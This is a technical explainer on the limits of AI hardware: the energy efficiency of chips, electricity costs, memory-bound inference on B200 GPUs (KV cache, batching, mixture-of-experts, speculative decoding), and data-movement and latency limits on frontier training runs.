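They then drew random values from the ranges, spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so an FP16 operation takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 one. The central estimate for FP16 is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's rated efficiency. One standard deviation either way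 is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The year in which chips would reach the limit depends on the growth rate as well, counting from the H100 in 2022:

| Growth in efficiency | 40-fold gain | 207-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.4% a year | 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 40% a year | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 26% a year (doubling every 3.0 years) | 2038 | 2045 | 2052 |

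A 207-fold gain would take 12 years at the fastest rate, 55.4% a year, and 23 years at the slowest. The earlier dates now look unlikely. Rubin is 1.23 times as efficient as the H100 in FP16, but it would have been nearly six times as efficient at the fastest rate and 2.5 times at the slowest. Progress would probably also slow before it stopped. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, assumes that hardware gains slow as they near the maximum.

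Rubin is further from the estimated physical limit in FP4 than in FP16. The central estimate of the limit is about 310 times Rubin's FP4 efficiency of 15.2 trillion operations per joule, compared with 170 times its FP16 efficiency. Under the squared rule, FP4 should use a sixteenth of the energy of FP16, but Rubin runs it only 8.75 times as fast at the same rated power. In principle, designers could still make four-bit arithmetic much more efficient without cutting more bits.

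The most important omission is memory. The lower end of the range for wire length counts only short wires inside the arithmetic units, and no input covers reading from HBM. By the energy figures above, an H100 running a program that performs 1,000 FLOP per byte uses 0.52 picojoules per operation for arithmetic and 0.09 for memory. If arithmetic reached the limit while the energy per byte stayed the same, the total would fall from 0.61 to about 0.10 picojoules, making the program six times as efficient rather than 207 times. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on cutting the energy of memory reads or doing far more arithmetic per byte.

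Other technologies could change the limit. Ho and colleagues assume digital chips that lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat, keep memory separate from arithmetic and run near room temperature. Reversible circuits would recover some of that energy, but they are hard to build. Chips that compute inside the memory would avoid many data transfers. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for analog circuits, which represent numbers as continuous physical quantities and need far fewer transistors for each multiplication. Ho and colleagues' estimate does not cover any of these designs, so it cannot show when computing as a whole will stop becoming more efficient.

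### What electricity costs

In 2023 Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10% of the chip's $30,000 price.

More recent figures include the power used by the rest of the building. In its cost model of a one-gigawatt GB200 data centre, Epoch AI assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average draw of 71% of capacity and a yearly PUE of 1.14. With the server and network overheads above, each GPU accounts for an average of 1.7 kilowatts. Five years of that electricity costs about $6,200, or 17% of the GPU's price of roughly $37,000.

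Electricity's share of the cost is smaller when servers, buildings and networking are included. In the model, the total is $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. The model's assumptions imply that about $590,000 of this, or 7%, is for electricity. The price of electricity would have to rise about 13-fold for it to make up half the total. Electricity is an even smaller fraction of recent rental prices. Running a GB200 GPU takes about 14 cents of electricity an hour, while the similar B200 rented for $8.92 an hour in early December 2026.

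Electricity would matter much more if chip prices fell towards production cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, almost the same as five years of electricity for one in a GB200 rack. Efficiency also limits how far cheaper chips can reduce the cost of computing. At its 2025 price of $26,000, an H100 costs about ten times as much as the $2,600 of electricity it would use in five years at full power. Even if the chip were free, the combined cost would fall only about elevenfold unless it also used less energy. For now, Ostrovsky (2026) expects in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies willing to pay for the chips will also be able to pay for the power. Efficiency matters to them mainly because it determines how much computing they can get from a site with a fixed power supply.

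## Calculating when memory limits inference

A B200 running a 70-billion-parameter language model has enough memory for six users at once if each gives the model 100,000 tokens to read. Reading that memory takes about 40 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chip's arithmetic units can be busy only about 2.5% of the time. These results can be calculated from a few datasheet figures and one formula.

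### The roofline

A program can't run faster than the chip's peak speed, and it can't calculate with data that hasn't arrived. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, combined the two limits:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph with logarithmic scales, attainable speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then levels off, like the outline of a roof. It levels off at the break-even intensity, which equals the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth.

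One example is an AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 15 gigabytes per second, which give it a break-even intensity of a little over 1 FLOP per byte. Its successor had four times the peak speed but the same bandwidth, so the break-even intensity rose to 4.4, and a program that performed 1 FLOP per byte gained nothing from the faster arithmetic.

The B200's break-even intensity depends on the version of the chip. For the version in eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA (2026) lists 180 gigabytes of memory, 7.7 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and 9,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, or 4,500 trillion dense. The often-quoted 192 gigabytes comes from launch coverage such as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. With the datasheet's bandwidth and dense FP8 speed, the B200 breaks even at 4,500 / 7.7 = 584 FLOP per byte. NVIDIA's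 DGX B200 page lists 64 terabytes per second for the whole server, or 8 per GPU, which would raise every memory-limited speed below by about 4%.

### Reading the prompt

During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together. Each token is a list of D numbers, and the model multiplies these lists by matrices of weights, as its parameters are also called. For T tokens and a matrix with D rows and F columns, the chip performs 2TDF FLOP. It reads the tokens and the matrix, then writes the result. If each number takes p bytes,

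arithmetic intensity = 2TDF / p(TD + DF + TF) ≈ 2T/p.

The approximation holds when T is much smaller than D and F, because the matrix then makes up nearly all the data. Intensity rises with the number of tokens because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token.

In 8-bit formats p is 1, so a B200 breaks even at 292 tokens. Most prompts are longer. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has matrices of 8,192 × 28,672 numbers. For one such matrix and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the full formula gives about 3,000 FLOP per byte, five times the break-even intensity. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates a similar threshold of 240 tokens for Google's TPU v5e in 16 bits and concludes that arithmetic almost always limits prefill.

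### Generating the answer

During decode, each token depends on the previous one, so the model has to run once for every token. For a single user, T is 1 and the intensity is only 2 FLOP per byte.

In a dense model, every token uses all the weights. With 70 billion 8-bit parameters, each step reads 70 gigabytes, which takes 9.1 milliseconds on a B200. A single user therefore gets at most 110 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token, two FLOP per parameter, takes 0.03 milliseconds.

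Providers use the chip better by running many users' requests in one batch, so that each weight the chip reads serves all of them. For short contexts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the time per step as

step time = max(pN/W, 2Nb/C),

where N is the number of parameters, W the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the peak FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. They are equal when

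b = pC/2W.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the break-even batch is the same for dense models of any size. On the B200 in FP8 it is 292:

| Batch size | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 110 | 110 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 9.1 | 110 | 3,520 | 11% |
| 292 | 9.1 | 110 | 32,100 | 100% |
| 584 | 18.2 | 55 | 32,100 | 100% |

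The model can serve up to 292 users at once without slowing any of them down. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without raising total throughput, and Erdil recommends sending them to another copy of the model.

Storing the weights in four bits and calculating in FP4 halves the time per step but leaves the break-even batch at 292, because the weights take half as many bytes and the arithmetic runs twice as fast. If the weights take eight bits but the chip calculates in FP16, the break-even batch falls to 146. On Rubin, the break-even batch in FP8 is about 398 at the 22 terabytes per second in NVIDIA's preliminary specifications, or about 456 at the reduced figure of 19.2 terabytes per second for the 72-GPU rack.

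### The KV cache

The table above leaves out the memory each user needs. In every layer of the model, a step called attention compares the new token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Recalculating these for every new token would waste a lot of arithmetic, so the chip stores them in memory as the KV cache and rereads them each time.

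The size of one user's cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

The 2 accounts for keys and values, and heads are parallel copies of the attention step. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, according to How To Scale Your Model. At 8 bits per number, the keys and values take up 164 kilobytes per token, or 16.4 gigabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. This is consistent with the 42.9 gigabytes that Patel and Singh list for a slightly longer context at 16 bits per number.

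After storing the weights, a B200 has 110 gigabytes left, enough for six such caches. Each step then reads 70 gigabytes of weights and 98 gigabytes of cache, which takes 21.9 milliseconds. Each user gets 46 tokens a second, and the chip produces 274 in total, which is less than 1% of what it could produce at the break-even batch with very short contexts.

Calculating how busy the arithmetic units are also requires counting the FLOP in attention. Erdil's formula for each new token is 4 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens in the context. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads, which share the eight key-value heads, so attention takes 262 billion FLOP at 100,000 tokens, nearly twice the 140 billion for the weights. For six users, all the arithmetic takes 0.54 of the 21.9 milliseconds, or 2.5%.

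The result depends heavily on the length of the context:

| Context (tokens) | Cache per user (GB) | Users that fit | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second, total | Arithmetic units busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 671 | 23.4 | 28,700 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 67 | 23.4 | 2,870 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 16.4 | 6 | 21.9 | 274 | 2.5% |

Step time hardly changes as context grows, because a chip with full memory reads nearly all of it at every step. Longer contexts mean that the same memory serves fewer users. At the early December 2026 short-term rental price of $8.92 an hour for a B200, a million output tokens would cost about $0.09 at the shortest context in the table and $9 at the longest.

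### Why larger batches don't help with the cache

All users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. Doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic in attention and the bytes the chip must read for it, so the intensity of attention stays the same. Erdil calculates this intensity as 2g/p, where g is the number of heads that share each key-value head. For Llama 3 70B in 8 bits, it is 16 FLOP per byte, less than 3% of what the B200 needs to break even. In models whose heads don't share, it is one-eighth of that.

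More memory would help only up to a point. If a B200 could hold an unlimited number of users with 100,000-token contexts, each user's share of the time spent reading the weights would be almost zero. But every new token would still require reading 16.4 gigabytes of cache, which takes 2.1 milliseconds. The chip could produce at most 470 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units would be busy at most 4.2% of the time.

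The B300 has more memory than the B200 but about the same bandwidth. It could serve 13 of these users at once and produce 367 tokens a second, about a third more than the B200. But each user would get only 28 tokens a second instead of 46, because each step would have to read more cache.

How To Scale Your Model calculates throughput for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older model with a larger cache, on eight TPU v5e chips. Each user with 8,192 tokens of context needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache. Going from one user to 16 raises total throughput from 201 to 788 tokens a second and fills the memory. Even if 240 users fitted, total throughput would reach only 964 tokens a second. With a cache one-fifth the size, it would reach 4,529.

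The Chinese developer DeepSeek has built models that avoid this limit by storing a compressed cache and doing several times more arithmetic with each number they read. Erdil finds that arithmetic often becomes the limit for such models once the context reaches about 10,000 tokens.

### Experts, reasoning and agents

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token. This makes decode much faster for a single user. With 8-bit weights, a B200 would have to read only 12.9 gigabytes per step and could produce almost 600 tokens a second, compared with 165 for a dense model of the same total size.

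The advantage shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens need different experts. If tokens pick experts at random, Erdil calculates that a batch of b tokens needs a share of

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of the experts, where s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, as Ma and Patterson note. If each token uses eight of them, s is 32. One user then needs 3% of the experts at each step, 32 users need 64% and 100 users need 96%.

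In a mixture-of-experts model, a large batch reads all the weights, but each token uses only the active ones. In the equations from Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), a lecture by Reiner Pope, memory time depends on total parameters and compute time on active parameters, so the break-even batch size rises by the ratio of total to active parameters. For Mixtral on a B200, it would be about 1,060 instead of 292. The chip also has to store every expert, which leaves less room for caches. Mixture-of-experts models thus use more memory to save arithmetic, even though memory is the scarcer of the two in decode.

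Reasoning models write many intermediate thoughts before they answer, which shifts work from prefill to decode. 20,000 tokens of reasoning take more than seven minutes at 46 tokens a second and add 3.3 gigabytes to the user's cache. *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2026) says that decode accounts for most of the waiting time as these outputs get longer.

Decode also uses much more chip time per token than prefill. At peak speed, a B200 would take about six seconds to prefill a 100,000-token prompt, or 60 microseconds per token. In the six-user example, each output token takes 3.6 milliseconds of chip time, 60 times as much. Generating about 1,650 tokens therefore takes as much chip time as prefilling the whole prompt.

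AI agents call a model repeatedly, adding the files and web pages they have read to its context. Providers can keep the cache between calls so that the model doesn't have to prefill the entire context each time, and How To Scale Your Model says that the main difficulty is finding enough memory for it. Servers often keep these caches in the host computer's ordinary memory, which is too slow for decode but much larger. The standard connection carries 64 gigabytes per second each way, so copying a 16.4-gigabyte cache back to the GPU takes about a quarter of a second, compared with six seconds to recalculate it. Reusing the cache saves arithmetic but doesn't speed up decode, so agents make memory even more important.

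### Speed for each user and cost per token

A single chip can generate at most 110 tokens a second for each user of the 70-billion-parameter model, whatever the batch size. To go faster, a provider has to split the weights among several chips, so that each reads only part of them. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time even when they send very little data.

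In a simplified version of his model, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond each time data passes from one chip to the next. The time per step is

4 × layers × 2 × (√n − 1) microseconds + pN/nW,

where n is the number of chips. Applied to the B200 example with short contexts and a break-even batch, the formula gives 343 tokens a second per user on four chips, at 1.3 times the cost per token on one chip. Nine chips reach 437 tokens a second at 2.3 times the cost. Sixteen chips are slower, at 402, and cost 4.4 times as much, because the delays now grow faster than the reading time shrinks.

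These speeds are too optimistic. In his full model of the H100, Erdil adds 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 microseconds to launch each piece of GPU code. Over the 320 exchanges in an 80-layer model, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per step, more than the whole step takes on nine chips in the simplified version. The full model also counts the time to send the data, which grows with the batch, so fast service requires small batches and the cost per token rises much more steeply with speed.

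The next table extends the same calculation to long contexts, with the 70-billion-parameter model split across a server with eight B200s. Every user has 100,000 tokens of context, each GPU costs $8.92 per hour, and the delays are Erdil's figures for the H100. The calculation does not include the time to send data between chips.

| Users | Memory used (GB, of 1,440) | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million output tokens |
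|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 180 | $110 |
| 17 | 349 | 102 | $11 |
| 83 | 1,430 | 37 | $6.50 |

The server has memory for 83 users because it stores the weights only once. Eight separate chips would each need their own copy, leaving room for only 48 users in total. Cutting the number of users from 83 to 17 makes the service almost three times as fast and less than twice as expensive. Going from 17 users to one less than doubles the speed and makes the service about ten times as expensive.

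The table also helps explain why researchers disagree about memory capacity. Ju and colleagues say it caps the number of users and therefore throughput, while Erdil says it rarely matters for efficient service on NVIDIA's chips. An H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so any service faster than about 41 tokens a second must leave some of it unread at each step. Capacity limits the cheapest and slowest service in the table, and bandwidth and delays limit the faster services.

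Providers seem to accept higher costs in exchange for speed. On H100s at $2 an hour, Erdil estimates that an efficient service for Llama 3 70B in 16 bits runs at 83 tokens a second per user and costs $0.70 per million tokens. If arithmetic were the only limit, a million tokens would cost $0.11. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers value a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed, which makes a token delivered twice as fast worth eight times as much. Erdil inferred this relationship from what providers sold, without survey data from customers.

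For short contexts, more memory bandwidth does little to increase a user's speed. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that the highest speed for a dense model grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Doubling bandwidth would therefore make the fastest possible service only 26% faster. Groq's chips keep the model in on-chip memory with up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times the H100's, but the fastest service on them was only two to three times as fast as on NVIDIA's chips. This fits the rule, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

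Measurements also fit the rule that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of model size. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling the smallest model's time by the square root of the parameter count gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

With long contexts, cost again depends directly on bandwidth. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. At 100,000 tokens of context, it has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token it generates. On an H100 rented at $2 an hour, these reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens at any batch size. Doubling the bandwidth at the same rental price would halve this cost.

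Speculative decoding gets around the limit of one token per read. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights only once. The large model rejects guesses in a way that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. If it accepts each guess with probability α, a round of γ guesses produces on average

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

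tokens. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 2.95. Suppose a single B200 runs the 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one as the guesser. Each round takes 13.2 milliseconds, so a lone user gets about 223 tokens a second instead of 110. This agrees with Erdil's estimate that speculative decoding can double speed at the same cost. It helps much less once arithmetic is the limit, because the large model still has to process every guess.

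### Overlap, delays and software

All these figures are upper limits on speed, and real systems fall short of them for several reasons.

Erdil's formula assumes that a chip can do all its reading and arithmetic at the same time. *How To Scale Your Model* assumes less overlap and adds the time to read the cache to the time for everything else. The two methods give the same result for six users at 100,000 tokens, because memory limits both parts. But for 671 users at 1,000 tokens, the second method gives a step time of 35 milliseconds instead of 23, and an output of 19,000 tokens a second instead of 28,700. The calculation is therefore least reliable near break-even, where reading and arithmetic take similar amounts of time.

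Chips don't sustain their rated speeds. Erdil assumes that an H100 reaches at most 75% of its memory bandwidth and 70% of its peak FLOP/s. If the B200 also reaches 75% of its bandwidth, a single user gets 82 tokens a second instead of 110. Poorly written software can reduce bandwidth much further. On the AMD processor that Williams and colleagues tested, bandwidth fell from 15 gigabytes per second to 2.7 when programmers left out two of three memory optimisations.

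Delays between chips also depend on software. Epoch AI's summary gives a minimum of 30 microseconds for one exchange among eight H100s, using a different communication method from the one in Erdil's full model. At that rate, 320 exchanges would take 9.6 milliseconds, longer than one B200 needs to read all the weights. Ma and Patterson argue that chip designers should pay more attention to these delays, because decode sends many small messages, for which delay matters more than link bandwidth.

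If a chip stops decoding to prefill one user's 100,000-token prompt, its other users wait at least six seconds. Many providers therefore run prefill and decoding on separate servers and send the finished cache across the network. Sending 16.4 gigabytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes about a third of a second.

Despite these omissions, simple calculations come fairly close to observed performance. How To Scale Your Model timed one layer of a small model on TPUs and found that throughput rose until the batch size reached about 240, as the formula predicts. Erdil's simplified model predicted speeds for two Llama 3 models within a factor of two of the fastest service on NVIDIA chips. The best provider of Llama 3 70B was faster than his full model allows without speculative decoding. Erdil takes this as a sign that the provider used speculative decoding, but acknowledges that its communication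 software may have been faster than he assumed.

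## Calculating when data movement limits training

During decode, a chip's arithmetic units wait for data because each weight the chip reads is used for only one token per user. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, each weight is used for thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Data movement becomes the limit again when a run is spread over millions of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is roughly 20 times the largest known run of 2026. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, reaches memory limits much sooner because it spends most of its time generating text.

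### How often training reuses each weight

Each training step processes a batch of text, often several million tokens long. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which measures how changing each weight would change the error. Every matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token.

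Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the example of Falcon-180B, an open-weight model trained with about four million tokens per batch. They estimate that each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix of weights by 2,048 tokens at a time. On an A100, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond in FP16, while moving the data to and from memory takes 0.11 milliseconds. The multiplication performs about 1,370 FLOP per byte, nine times the A100's break-even intensity.

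That margin shrinks as developers divide the same work among more chips, because each chip gets smaller matrices. In FP8, square matrices need at least 896 rows and columns to keep an H100's tensor cores busy.

### The operations that memory does limit

Some operations reuse almost none of the data they read. Normalisation rescales a token's numbers to a standard range, and an activation function changes each number separately. Both read a number, do a few calculations on it and write it back, so they perform about 1 FLOP per byte moved.

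Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured what these operations cost in one layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, on a V100:

| Operation | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Activation functions and other element-by-element steps | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Much of the wasted time came from running each operation as a separate program, which wrote its results to memory for the next program to read back. Ivanov and colleagues fused operations, so that one program did several in a row while the numbers were still on the chip. This cut data movement by about 23%. They also changed the order in which the GPU stored its matrices, which sped up some multiplications. Together the changes made the layer 1.30 times as fast as in PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and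 1.08 times as fast as in DeepSpeed, a library that engineers had tuned by hand for BERT.

Newer chips make fusion more important. The H100's tensor cores are eight times as fast as the V100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 3.7 times as high. If matrix multiplication in the unfused layer ran eight times as fast and the other operations ran 3.7 times as fast, the other operations would take 58% of the time instead of 39%.

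Larger models have the opposite effect. The arithmetic in matrix multiplication grows with the square of a model's width (how many numbers represent each token), while the other operations grow only in proportion to width. BERT's width was 1,024 and Falcon-180B's is 12,288. At Falcon's width, the 58% would fall to about 10%, even without fusion. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that memory limited training, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out the operations other than matrix multiplication as negligible, but the two studies consider models of very different sizes.

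The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, also does little arithmetic per byte. Adam, the most common one, moves about 28 bytes for each parameter it updates. On an H100, this update takes as long as the FP16 arithmetic for 1,400 tokens. But the optimiser runs only once per batch, so if a copy of the model processes 100,000 tokens between updates, it adds 1.4% to the arithmetic time.

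### Memory for each parameter

Training needs far more memory than inference. A common setup with Adam and 16-bit arithmetic stores:

| For each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients, in 32 bits | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

The 32-bit copy is there because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number. Some developers keep the running averages in 16 bits, which saves four bytes per parameter.

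At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.12 terabytes, the entire memory of 14 H100s. A trillion-parameter model needs 56 B300s, though its 16-bit weights alone would fit in seven.

The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. The memory they need depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens being processed. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and each layer saves ten lists of 8,192 numbers for every token, at 16 bits per number. The activations then take up 13 megabytes per token, or 107 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens, which is about 1.5 bytes per parameter. Developers can save fewer activations and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass and raises the arithmetic by a third.

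### Four ways to divide a model

Developers have four main ways to divide the work among chips. The last column of the table shows the results of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas for the same 70-billion-parameter model, divided eight ways, with four million tokens per batch. The expert row is for a mixture-of-experts model that has the same width and number of layers and uses one expert per token.

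| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often | Numbers exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model, for part of the batch | Gradients | Once per batch | 245,000 |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix | Partial results | In every layer, forward and backward | 18 million |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's activations | Where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin, forward and backward | 115,000 |
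| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's activations | Whenever the next layer's expert is on another chip, forward and backward | 1.1 million |

In data parallelism, every chip needs the sum of all the chips' gradients, so it receives about two numbers per parameter. In the simplest version, each chip also stores all 16 bytes per parameter. Developers can instead split the optimiser's work among the chips, so that each stores only its share of the 32-bit data. With 64 copies of the model, this cuts each chip's storage to 4.2 bytes per parameter without adding traffic.

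Pipeline parallelism sends the least data, but chips with later layers have to wait for those with earlier ones. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into small pieces and sending them through one after another. With N groups of layers and m pieces, the chips are idle for a share

(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

of the time. For eight groups, that is 47% with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Smaller pieces do less arithmetic for each weight the chip reads, however. A newer schedule fills the gaps by postponing calculations that no other chip is waiting for, but it takes about twice as much memory.

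Tensor parallelism sends far more data between chips than data or pipeline parallelism, so developers usually limit it to chips joined by fast links such as NVLink. They still need it in the largest runs, because the batch size and the number of layers limit how many chips data and pipeline parallelism can use.

### When utilisation starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated ever larger training runs on H100s and searched for the best mix of the four methods at each size. They assumed that each run lasts three months and uses 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They counted only the large matrix multiplications and assumed that GPUs never fail. They considered utilisation to have fallen only when it was below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

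Batch size is the most important assumption. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but accuracy eventually stops being useful. In the approximation they cite, the progress from one step is

maximum progress / (1 + n/b),

where b is the batch size and n, the critical batch size, depends on how noisy the gradients are. A batch of size n makes half the maximum progress. Quadrupling it takes four times the arithmetic but raises progress only to 80%. The simulation starts with about four million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and lets the batch grow with the sixth root of the run's total FLOP.

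On these assumptions, utilisation starts to fall at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model at that threshold would have 13 trillion parameters and batches of about 27 million tokens. Training it in three months would take at least 2.6 million H100s, with almost ten million steps of 0.8 seconds each. Each batch would have only about ten tokens per GPU, so the developer would have to split the model itself into very small pieces. Exchanging results would then take longer than the arithmetic.

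Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit. For dense models, it is slightly higher on the A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, than on the faster H100. From the A100 to the H100, the arithmetic speed of an eight-GPU server roughly tripled, but its network bandwidth to other servers only doubled.

### The latency limit

Adding chips and links can make up for low bandwidth but lowers utilisation. It also cannot remove the delays between steps that must happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They double this to 9 microseconds to allow for network delays.

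The simplified model has 100 blocks, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two stages in the backward pass. One training step therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, which allows 2.2 billion steps in three months. At four million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 440 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips would not allow a larger run in that time. Good utilisation becomes impossible at about a ninth of this size.

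### What would move the limits

The table shows where utilisation starts to fall for dense models under different assumptions:

| Change | FLOP |
|---|---|
| None (H100 servers) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| H100 servers, but useful batch size grows much faster | 3 × 10³³ |

Shorter delays and faster links help much more together than separately, because removing one bottleneck soon exposes the other. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delays may be the most that technology similar to today's can achieve.

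The last row assumes that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of training FLOP, as DeepSeek reported in 2024. That result may not apply here, because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this case rather optimistic. The difference of five orders of magnitude between the first and last rows depends on one poorly measured exponent.

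In the simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Halving the layers while keeping the same number of parameters would quadruple this maximum, but researchers know little about how much worse such wide, shallow models would perform. Doubling the length of the run would also quadruple it. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

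Training on more than 20 tokens per parameter lowers the limits. For the same total FLOP, the model is smaller, so there is less of it to divide among accelerators, and training takes more sequential steps.

### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training computation of any model, at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 21 times larger. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach that limit around August 2028 and the latency limit in late 2032.

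The estimate for Astra fits what is known about its hardware. OpenAI's vice-president of research said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for pre-training (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). If these were GB200s at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need 109 days in FP16 or about 54 in FP8. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That many GB200s would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months of FP16 training at the same utilisation, less than a sixth of the limit.

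Even so, nobody outside the companies knows exactly how close the largest runs are to the limit. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training compute. The documentation for Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error margins of 3, 10 or 31 times in either direction, depending on the evidence. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error shifts the date of reaching the limit by 1.4 years. The compute totals also include training after pre-training, which the simulation does not cover.

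Newer hardware probably raises the first limit. The simulation used servers with eight H100s, while a GB200 rack joins 72 GPUs with NVLink. If each GPU's connection outside the rack is as fast as in the H100 servers, applying Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula to whole racks gives a limit of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times higher. Training runs would reach it around the beginning of 2030.

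Cost may limit training before data movement does. At 40% utilisation and the September 2024 H100 rental price of $3.50 an hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost $49 billion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of answers. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning involves decode, which memory bandwidth usually limits.

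Recent measurements find that writing the answers takes between half and nearly all of the time:

| Source | Workload | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* (2025) | Mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| | Code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Requests from a real service | 49% |
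| | The same, with longer reasoning | 58% |
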